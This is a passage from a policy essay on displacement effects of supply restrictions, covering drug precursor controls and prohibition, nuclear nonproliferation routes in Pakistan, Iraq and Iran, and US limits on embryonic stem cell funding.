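*The quaalude lesson* says that, according to experts, the methamphetamine epidemic would probably never have happened if the DEA had followed the same strategy from the start. That seems too optimistic, because complete control of both precursors would still have left open the method Mexican producers later adopted, though it might have delayed them by several years.

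Other interruptions of supply look more like what happened with methamphetamine than with Quaaludes. When the United States restricted chemicals used to process cocaine in 1989, the price of cocaine rose by 36%, but availability recovered within one or two years. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* lists this case along with a later American restriction and heroin shortages in Australia in 2000 and Western Europe in 2010. All four interruptions were temporary, and it isn't clear why they happened when other efforts failed to interrupt supply.

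### Another drug or another road

A user who can't get one drug may take a different one. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced OxyContin, a widely abused prescription painkiller, with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. Patients could still swallow it, but people who wanted a quick high lost the easiest way to get one.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the pill was reformulated. Misuse fell most where it had been highest, and heroin deaths rose most in the same states. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the next month, with faster growth where people had had more access to heroin and opioids. It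 estimated that for every opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one more heroin death.

This doesn't mean everyone switched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse the pills and 0.5% of them die each year, which is five deaths. If 750 of them stop and 250 move to heroin, which kills 2% of its users a year, there are still five deaths. Displacement is 25% measured in users but 100% measured in deaths. A ban can save no lives even when most people obey it, if the remaining route is dangerous enough. However, the two papers cover only the early years, and the new pill may have kept some people from ever starting, a benefit that would take longer to appear.

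Suppliers can also keep making the same drug but move production elsewhere. Researchers call this the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. In the 1990s Bolivia and Peru destroyed fields of coca, the plant from which traffickers make cocaine, and growers in Colombia planted more. In the 2000s Colombia destroyed coca fields too, but cultivation grew again in Peru and Bolivia, and the total stayed about the same.

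That history is suggestive, but it can't show how much coca farmers would have planted without the campaigns. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, used a better test. Police often crack down where they expect trouble, so simply comparing towns with and without a crackdown is misleading. Dell instead compared towns where the National Action Party (PAN), which was leading the national campaign against traffickers, barely won or barely lost mayoral elections between 2007 and 2010. The two groups of towns were otherwise much alike.

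She then treated Mexico's roads as a network on which traffickers take the shortest route from drug-producing areas to the American border. When a PAN mayor narrowly won a town on the route, the model rerouted traffic along the shortest way around it. A fuller version also accounted for congestion where several routes coincided. The value of drugs the authorities seized rose by 18% in municipalities that acquired a predicted route. Dell hadn't used changes in seizures to work out the routes, so this is good evidence that traffickers moved roughly where she expected.

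Violence rose on the new routes, where the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month went from 4.8% to 6.2%. The increase was much larger in the towns that had elected PAN mayors, which had 27 to 33 more such killings a year per 100,000 people than towns where PAN narrowly lost. Over 85% of the drug-related violence was between traffickers, and Dell thought rivals were trying to take over towns where the crackdown had weakened the group in charge.

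Dell couldn't estimate how much of the drugs had moved and how much had disappeared, because that would have required guesses about cultivation and seizure rates, but she thought a large, lasting fall in consumption was unlikely. Mexican heroin's share of the American market grew during the campaign. She cited an estimate by Kuziemko and Levitt that a fifteenfold rise in American imprisonment for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 had raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15%. With an elasticity of demand of about −0.5, that would have cut consumption by at most 2.5 to 7.5%.

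A partial ban is unusually likely to fail on roads, because a lorry can nearly always take another route at little extra cost. Traffickers operated in about two thirds of Mexico's 2,456 municipalities, whereas Haislip had only a handful of methaqualone factories to visit. Dell similarly noted that diversion matters less for crimes that can happen only in one particular place.

### Do bans make drugs stronger?

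Opponents of prohibition often add that bans push people towards stronger products, because smugglers have to hide what they sell. They call this the iron law of prohibition. Suppose hiding and moving a litre of any drink costs $8. A litre of beer at 5% contains 50 millilitres of alcohol and a litre of whiskey at 40% contains 400, so smuggling costs 16 cents per millilitre of alcohol for beer and 2 cents for whiskey. Even drinkers who prefer beer may then switch to whiskey.

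Mark Thornton argued in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, that the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 pushed drinkers towards spirits. The price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by only 270%, and people drank more spirits than before Prohibition. Thornton took these prices from the economist Irving Fisher, who had used them as evidence that Prohibition was working because it made alcohol more expensive.

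Methamphetamine fits the iron law much less well. Its purity fell by more than three quarters in 1995, and the Mexican controls led producers to a weaker form of it. The difference may depend on whether the authorities target transport or ingredients. Suppliers make a drug stronger to save space when transport is the dangerous part, but when an ingredient is scarce, they stretch it or use a worse one. The iron law therefore looks more like a tendency of bans that target transport.

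Americans drank less overall during Prohibition, even if they switched to spirits. There are no reliable sales figures for an illegal product, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on mortality, mental health and crime. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level. It then rose over several years, but even after smugglers and bootleggers had had that time to organise, it was only 60 to 70% of the earlier level.

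It is less certain that the law itself was still keeping consumption down by then. Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank about as much just after Prohibition ended as in its last years, and that drinking took roughly a decade to return to its earlier level. Perhaps people had lost the habit, or something else, such as the Depression, kept them from drinking more.

Jeffrey Miron was more sceptical in a later paper, *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999). He concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Among the reasons he suggested was that black-market suppliers could evade the law cheaply, so prices didn't rise much. That is hard to reconcile with Thornton's figures. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, compared states' death rates from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy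 drinking. They estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis by about 10 to 20%, while state bans had hardly any effect.

Even the lower figure in that range is above zero, although by every account people widely evaded the ban. But three estimates involving the same economist range from a large fall in drinking to a possible rise, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. People bringing in alcohol from neighbouring states could explain the weaker result for the state bans, though the abstract of the 2003 paper reports no test of this.

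### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid so strong that a small parcel can supply many users, which is why people who believe in the iron law of prohibition often cite it. In 2019 China, which had been a major source of the finished drug, controlled all fentanyl-like drugs as a class instead of listing them one at a time.

*Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* describes how suppliers quickly began to ship precursors that the Chinese restrictions didn't cover. After international rules banned the two main precursors, producers made and shipped alternatives. Mexican criminal groups, chiefly the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels, turned the precursors into fentanyl and distributed it, using laboratories and trading routes they already had for other drugs.

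American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, kept rising for about four years after the Chinese ban. They might have risen faster without it, but the ban didn't stop the supply. By 2023, these deaths had reached 76,000 a year, more than 25 times the number fifteen years earlier.

Overdose deaths then began to fall in the middle of 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), a short paper in *Science*, combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among users on Reddit. It suggested that the fentanyl trade had suffered a major disruption, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. According to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026), fentanyl became scarcer and less potent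 across North America, and the researchers thought tighter Chinese controls on precursors were the likely cause.

Nobody can observe the traffickers' stocks directly, so the evidence is circumstantial. Maryland Today, published by the lead author's university, stated more firmly than the paper that a change in precursor availability was likely what had saved lives.

There are several rival explanations. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the work of the harm-reduction movement, which tries to make drug use safer, and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. A 2026 post for the Cato Institute pointed to safer habits among users and better access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. The post called the *Science* paper excellent and accepted that a temporary supply shock may have contributed,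 but found no sign that a tougher war on drugs was responsible.

The fall in potency is the best reason to take the supply explanation seriously. If people had only become more careful or had more naloxone at hand, fewer would have died, but the drug needn't have become weaker. The deaths of many regular users would have reduced demand, but that gives dealers no obvious reason to dilute what they sell. The decline also reached Canada, which is hard to explain by American policy alone. A $344 million federal trial of community programmes, including wider naloxone distribution and better access to treatment, found no reduction in deaths. Several causes could still have combined, and dealers may have weakened the drug on purpose because it was killing their customers.

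If there was a supply shock, it came from restricting precursors, which is not how most drug enforcement works. Jonathan Caulkins, a co-author of the paper, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that seizing a big shipment "doesn't inflict very much pain on the bad guys", since they can usually replace it. A shortage of precursors affects every producer who depends on the same suppliers. China's 2019 ban closed the trade in the finished drug but left the ingredients available. On this account, later closing part of the trade in ingredients did far more to reduce supply.

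It may also have lasted longer than earlier shocks. Methamphetamine recovered within eighteen months in the 1990s, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that overdose deaths were still falling two and a half years after the decline began. But other causes could now be driving the decline. In April 2026, fentanyl was still the leading cause of fatal overdoses in the United States, and traffickers were still introducing new synthetic drugs.

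## How does nuclear nonproliferation deal with several routes to one weapon?

Every nuclear weapon so far has started with uranium, whereas drug makers have often switched ingredients when governments restricted the old ones. A weapon's explosive core consists of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both come from specialised plants that are hard to build. This makes the routes to a nuclear weapon easier to close than those to most technologies, though governments have never closed them all.

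Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that keeps a nuclear chain reaction going. Enrichment plants raise that share, now mostly with gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bomb makers want about 90%. Gas centrifuges can produce both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

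Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it from uranium, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the used fuel. A government that wants a bomb therefore needs either an enrichment plant or both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and it can give a peaceful reason for building any of them. Reactors generate electricity and make medical isotopes, and some countries recycle the separated plutonium as fuel.

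Both routes need uranium, so anyone who controlled all the uranium could block both. But power companies need it too, so a complete ban on uranium would also end nuclear power.

### The plan of 1946

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed a way round this problem. The report is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, who led the State Department committee that commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

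The consultants first tried to design inspections that would enforce a ban on bombs, but unanimously concluded that inspections alone couldn't do it. Nuclear power and bombs require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with a lawful plant. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors. They would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, and the job would appeal mainly to the sort of man who joined the Prohibition squads. They would be slow to notice new methods because they couldn't search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each country would also have a reason to cheat if it feared that its rivals were cheating.

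Barnard and colleagues wrote that controls must cover "all of the various paths" from the raw material to the weapon, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough. They didn't think control was hopeless, since uranium was indispensable and rich deposits occurred in relatively few places.

They proposed an international authority that would carry out the dangerous steps itself. It would own and run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on nuclear explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive materials, small research reactors, and power reactors whose fuel the authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb. About half of all nuclear electricity would come from the authority's reactors, and anyone could compete to supply the other half.

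Under this plan, inspectors would no longer have to work out a country's intentions. If a country opened its own uranium mine, the mine would be illegal and a warning to everyone else. The consultants thought illegal operations would be far easier to detect than the misuse of lawful ones. A country might still seize the plants on its territory, so the authority would spread plants among countries to keep a strategic balance.

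The consultants didn't expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Uranium remained indispensable, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. The idea that plutonium could be denatured was a more serious mistake, because many of the reactors they wanted to leave in private hands depended on denaturing. They did expect the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and wanted the authority to keep redrawing it.

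The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

### Inspections and supplier controls

Governments eventually set up a system much like the one Barnard and colleagues had warned against. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment and reprocessing, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep the weapons they had. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

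Governments that export nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a further control after India exploded a device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The group agrees on lists of goods that its members should export only under conditions. There is no central authority, and each government applies the lists under its own law, as Canada's nuclear regulator explained in CNSC's *DIS-15-01*, a proposal to bring Canadian rules into line with 53 amendments the group had approved in 2013. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) described several strains on these controls: nuclear companies were buying more of their parts outside the established industrial countries, brokers were working from countries outside the group, and China and India were on the way to becoming major suppliers.

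Even so, only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons. The nine that have them today are the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The tenth, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Ten is between a quarter and a third of the 31 to 38 programmes in Maas's survey. Barnard and colleagues had expected other nations to have an overwhelming incentive to develop atomic energy, and thought the chances of safety were "hopeless" if nations carried out the dangerous steps themselves.

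In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that only explored the option of nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Argentina as countries that pursued it to a limited extent. He thinks a significant reason they went no further was that none of them had a clear motive to. If so, we can learn little from these countries about what happens when somebody badly wants the weapon and finds a route closed.

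### Pakistan had already started on the other route

In 1976 Pakistan signed a contract with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. The plant could have handled a hundred tonnes of used fuel a year, more than five times what Pakistan's only power reactor produced, and separated enough plutonium for perhaps thirty weapons. France withdrew in 1978, the same year American officials discovered that Pakistan was moving quickly on uranium enrichment. The timing made it look as if closing the plutonium route had pushed Pakistan to enrichment.

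The dates don't support this. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, says Pakistan began shopping for enrichment equipment in the early 1970s. A.Q. Khan, who had stolen centrifuge plans from the European fuel company Urenco, took charge of the enrichment laboratory at Kahuta in 1976, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 4 June 1978 he was describing early tests of his centrifuges in a letter quoted in The Nation's *Pakistan’s Bomb*. His laboratory can't have got that far in response to a decision France made the same year.

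Pakistan appeared to switch routes because the United States learned of the second, enrichment, just as the first was closing. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* show that the CIA and the State Department discovered the enrichment work late. Measuring displacement by counting the work found after a ban can lead to the same mistake, because some of that work may have started before the ban.

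France's withdrawal may still have made enrichment more important to Pakistan. Western governments had been cancelling similar deals since the mid-1970s, so Pakistan's leaders had good reason to doubt that the French plant would ever arrive, and a second route was an obvious precaution. Other documents from the National Security Archive show that Pakistan then had trouble carrying on at Chashma alone. In January 1979, American intelligence still expected a plutonium device first, by 1982, and a uranium weapon in 1983 or 1984. But weapon-grade uranium came first. *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, a participant's account in Arab News, dates it to 1983 at the latest. Pakistan didn't start up a reactor dedicated to making plutonium for weapons until the late 1990s.

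Closing the French route therefore seems to have delayed Pakistan's plutonium by many years, but its first bomb by much less, if at all. According to the Wilson Center, American officials believed that export controls could at least delay Pakistan's enrichment programme and make it more expensive, even if they couldn't stop it.

### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq offers a cleaner test because a single air raid closed its route. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor that Israel feared would produce plutonium for a bomb. Iraq then began a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium.

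*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to argue that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor caused Iraq's covert nuclear weapons programme. Before the attack, Iraq's nuclear work mostly lacked direction, and political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", as quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and its fuel supply would probably have stopped if Iraq had been caught misusing it. The covert programme that followed the attack was grossly inefficient, but within ten years it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon.

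Criminologists would call this displacement of more than 100%, because Iraq went from having a reactor that wasn't serving a weapons programme to having a weapons programme. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, so the attack increased Iraq's effort and reduced what that effort could achieve.

Defenders of the attack start from that second finding. They argue that Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb sooner or later, and that without the attack he would have had a working reactor when he decided to build one. The extra time was decisive because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before it had produced a weapon.

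Braut-Hegghammer's evidence about Iraq in 1981 is stronger than any guess about what Saddam would have done later, but it can't rule out that he would have ordered a bomb anyway after a few years, in the middle of a long war with Iran. Iraq might well have built a bomb if it had not invaded Kuwait, and the attack's defenders can hardly take credit for that invasion. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a weapons programme underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

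### Four pathways in Iran

Negotiators took a broader approach to Iran. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama White House said the deal "blocks every possible pathway" to a bomb, and counted four. The table shows the main terms for each. Most of the figures come from NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats.

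| Pathway | What Iran accepted | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium from the Natanz plant | At most 5,060 enriching centrifuges, all of an old model; enrichment to 3.67% at most; a stockpile of no more than 300 kg | Lawful enrichment for fuel, and tests of a few newer centrifuges |
| Uranium from Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | No enrichment; conversion to research | Turning the plant back, in view of the inspectors |
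| Plutonium from the Arak reactor | Removal of the reactor's core, which Iran filled with concrete | A redesigned reactor that would make far less plutonium |
| A secret programme | Inspection of the whole uranium supply chain; a quick way to restore sanctions | Hidden sites that the inspectors failed to find |

The Arak reactor could have made enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year, and filling its core with concrete came closest to actually closing a route. The limits at Natanz were meant to make the route take longer. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. NTI said it rose from a few weeks to a year, although the Arms Control Association (2024) gave a starting point of two to three months. The one-year figure isn't in the deal itself. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*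 describes it as an American negotiating aim. Such estimates also depend on technical assumptions.

The fourth pathway, through secret facilities, needed a different approach because nobody can dismantle a plant they haven't found. The Congressional Research Service thought that Iran would probably use secret facilities if it made material for weapons, since the IAEA would almost certainly notice an attempt at the known ones. The negotiators therefore arranged for inspectors to watch every stage of uranium production, from the mine onwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 30% chance of finding any one hidden site. If a country can quietly take uranium from its lawful mines and factories, it needs to hide only an enrichment plant, and has a 70% chance of succeeding. If inspectors are watching the lawful supply, it may need to hide a mine, a mill, a conversion plant and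 an enrichment plant. Its chance of keeping all four secret is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, if the discoveries are independent. Inspectors don't have to know which secret route a country will choose, as long as every such route needs several hidden sites.

Most of the deal's main limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that campaigned against the deal, argued that it had therefore never permanently blocked the pathways. This is a fair objection to the White House's slogan, but a much weaker one to the deal as a way of gaining time. Critics of the deal needed to show that something else would have gained more time.

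The deal didn't last long enough to settle the argument, because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits and began enriching uranium to 60%. The Center for International Policy's *Trump's Validation of the Iran Deal is Now Complete* treats this as evidence that the deal had worked, since Iran had no highly enriched uranium while it was in force. That does suggest the routes stayed closed for the first few years, when Iran was getting something in return. But Iran had little reason to cheat in those years if it could wait for the limits to expire.

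Iran got round the 2015 nuclear deal by returning to its uranium enrichment plants, a route the deal had covered. This time its engineers learned to operate much better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association considers that knowledge irreversible, so restoring the old limits wouldn't restore the old breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

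In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. Just before the attacks, the IAEA had reported no sign of a systematic weapons programme, although it believes Iran had an organised one until 2003. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, later said the damage had set Iran back considerably. But he added that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

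The attacks also caused inspectors to lose most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The day before the war, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the next day. They never got there and still don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). European governments restored UN sanctions that September.

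American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in a second, longer war that began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but negotiations over limits on Iran's nuclear work never got going. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By 13 November inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station but still couldn't get into the other key facilities. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they had also lost track of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

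The bombing damaged the plants that inspectors could see, but it also removed most of the means of finding any hidden ones. Outsiders can no longer tell whether Iran is following Iraq's example after 1981, though none of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Iran starts with far more material and experience than Iraq had.

### Did centrifuges make supplier controls useless?

The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity. Barnard and colleagues thought in 1946 that enrichment would quite probably always need such plants, but cautioned that this was "not a law of nature". They were right to be cautious, because a centrifuge plant can be small and use little power, which makes it much easier to hide.

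Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly every country can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that suppliers can control. The machine has hardly changed, while ordinary factories have become far better. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014).

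Most countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built bombs. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggested that most of these countries valued their economic and security ties with opponents of proliferation, especially the United States, more than they valued a weapon. He concluded that governments should focus less on technology and more on the threats and desire for status that make countries want nuclear weapons.

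Supplier controls make particular routes to a nuclear weapon harder and more expensive, while an alliance or a better reputation reduces what a country would gain from having one. Reducing that gain works on every route at once, including routes that nobody has found, but it is much harder to do for a country like North Korea, which has few friends to lose.

Montgomery argues well against the claim that spreading technology leads to more bombs. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea may have helped them less than many people assume. Urenco had already abandoned the design he stole. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and came without the designers' tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. Since his customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000 they knew that he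 was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. This intelligence also helped someone sabotage Iran's centrifuges. North Korea later made good use of the technology, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

Part of this evidence supports Kemp. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simpler machine themselves. This estimate conflicts with the memory of the participant in Arab News, who said Pakistan succeeded "in record time". Khan's customers may have been slow because they bought a complicated design, and a country that ignored the black market might have done better.

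Recent nuclear weapons programmes have succeeded less often than early ones, which suggests that technology is not the main obstacle. Hymans (2013) found in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that every dedicated weapons project that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, but only three of the ten that began later did. Hymans has long argued that how governments treat their scientists matters more than access to equipment.

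The countries that tried after 1970 were probably different, though. By then, many well-organised countries with powerful allies had promised not to build weapons. Montgomery notes that most kinds of personal dictatorship seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they run their programmes badly. That fits Kemp's account of Libya, and possibly Iraq, where weak institutions were the main obstacle and supplier controls added to the difficulty. Kemp accepts that such controls are still useful in these cases, as well as against better centrifuges and routes that don't use centrifuges.

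Both sides therefore agree that supplier controls do most to stop governments that would have struggled anyway and least to stop competent ones. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins agreed with Kemp about where the emphasis should lie, but noted that American specialists had been arguing about it since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to settle it.

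### Nobody sells bombs for a living

There is no private market for nuclear weapons. The only serious customers for them are governments. There are fewer than two hundred governments, and most have never wanted nuclear weapons. A government that wants protection may accept an alliance instead, but there is no similar harmless substitute for profit. A company that gives up a profitable product wants compensation, and another company may take its place.

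The aim was also more forgiving. Ending up with ten nuclear-armed countries rather than thirty is a considerable achievement, but it would be a complete failure if the first successful bomb had been the catastrophe. A bomb also can't be copied like a computer program. Each one needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, so people looking for a counterpart in AI usually point to the chips.

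The money comes from an adjacent field, making reactor fuel. Urenco developed its centrifuges to sell enriched uranium to power stations, and Khan stole the plans from Urenco. Companies still have a reason to look for cheaper methods, even when those might also be easier to hide. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes how General Electric acquired the rights to an Australian laser enrichment method in 2006. Few people took much notice, because laser enrichment had been open and well funded for decades without becoming profitable. An American company had dropped its own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and had given up on the Australian method four years later because it was too expensive.

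## Where do scientists go when one line of research is closed?

Engineers could keep working on laser enrichment for decades because nobody had closed that line of research. When a government does close one, some scientists move to a related field. Others find private money, team up with colleagues abroad, or give up.

The best-measured case is the limit the United States put on embryonic stem cell research in 2001. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can grow into any type of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to study early development and repair damaged organs. But collecting the cells destroys the embryo, and many people consider that killing a human being.

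### The American limit on stem cell money

James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. In 2000 the Clinton administration offered to fund work on cells that others had obtained, but it left office before making any grants.

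In August 2001 President Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a stock of cells that keeps multiplying, so laboratories can share it. Companies, charities and state governments could still fund research on newer lines.

This was a very mild restriction, and it allowed the first federal grants for the field. But scientists had expected more, and most of the old cell lines contained traces of mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treatments. A laboratory that used federal money for old lines and private money for new ones also had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate.

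Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much the 2001 policy reduced American stem cell research. They took 16 papers that a government report had listed as seminal just before the policy was announced, and counted how many later papers cited them each year. For comparison, they did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. They needed a comparison because the stem cell field was new and growing everywhere, and other countries were catching up with the United States in most sciences, so counting stem cell papers before and after 2001 would have revealed little about the policy's effect. Both fields had begun growing quickly in 1998, mainly in the United States, and hardly any laboratory worked in both, so the policy was unlikely to push scientists from one into the other.

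Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans and foreigners each write 100 follow-on papers in each field before the policy. A few years later, foreigners write 200 in each, while Americans write 180 on RNA interference, which is unrestricted, and 108 on stem cells, which are restricted. American output is 90% of foreign output on RNA interference and 54% on stem cells. Dividing 54 by 90 gives 60%, so the shortfall is 40%. Looking at stem cells alone would have put it at 46%, because Americans would have fallen somewhat behind anyway.

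The actual shortfall in American output was 35 to 40%. It was worst in 2002 and 2003, at about 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a difference between American and foreign output.

American output had already dropped by half in 2001. The August announcement can't have caused much of that, since a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues point to the disputed presidential election, which left scientists unsure what the government would allow or fund. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the policy and the uncertainty. Some of these scientists may have been responding to a rule that didn't exist yet, like the English investors who avoided sawmills.

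Recovery depended on finding other money. The top 25 American universities lost about a third of their expected output on average, but recovered almost completely after 2003. Other institutions lost 46% and still hadn't fully recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell below the expected number only in 2001. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. State governments also promised money, but the first state grants came in December 2005, too late to have started the recovery.

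By contrast, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found no significant overall loss to American research. Their study, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The table shows each group of countries' share of the world's papers between about 1999 and 2010.

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
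|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with tight limits | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The two papers disagree less than it seems. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe early loss would barely change the total of 1,847. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag followed by a recovery, though they gave more credit to state funding, which reached $250 million in 2007. Private donors probably started the recovery and the states sustained it. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* also reports no lasting American decline, but allows for a short delay after 2001.

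The loss was also concentrated in the research the policy targeted. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the Americans lost ground in making new cell lines. According to Vakili and colleagues, the reduction was only about 6% relative to American performance in the field as a whole, and such work made up less than a tenth of the papers.

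Countries with tight limits, such as Germany, Japan and Italy, did much worse, with a share of embryonic stem cell papers less than half their share in either of the other fields. In most of these countries some of the research was illegal, whereas American scientists only had to find other funding. This suggests that banning research suppresses it far more than refusing to fund it. But scientists in those countries may also have shared the moral objections that produced the laws, which could explain some of the difference.

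### Did the limits lead to a better method?

In Gans's model, every scientist whose path the regulator closes moves to the other path. American stem cell researchers had obvious alternatives. They could work on animal cells or on adult stem cells, which come from tissues such as blood and can turn into fewer types of cell than embryonic stem cells can. Furman and colleagues expected so many researchers to switch to these fields that they chose not to use them as their main comparison.

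When they tried the comparison anyway, the American shortfall was smaller, and it was statistically significant only in 2002 and 2003. If many American scientists had moved to animal and adult stem cells, the United States would have gained ground there, and the shortfall in its embryonic research would have looked larger, not smaller. Perhaps few people moved. Many laboratories also used several kinds of stem cell together, so a setback in one kind of work may have slowed the others.

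Citation counts can miss scientists who switch to an entirely new approach. Furman and colleagues tracked research that built on papers from before the policy, and they warned that their method can't detect such a switch.

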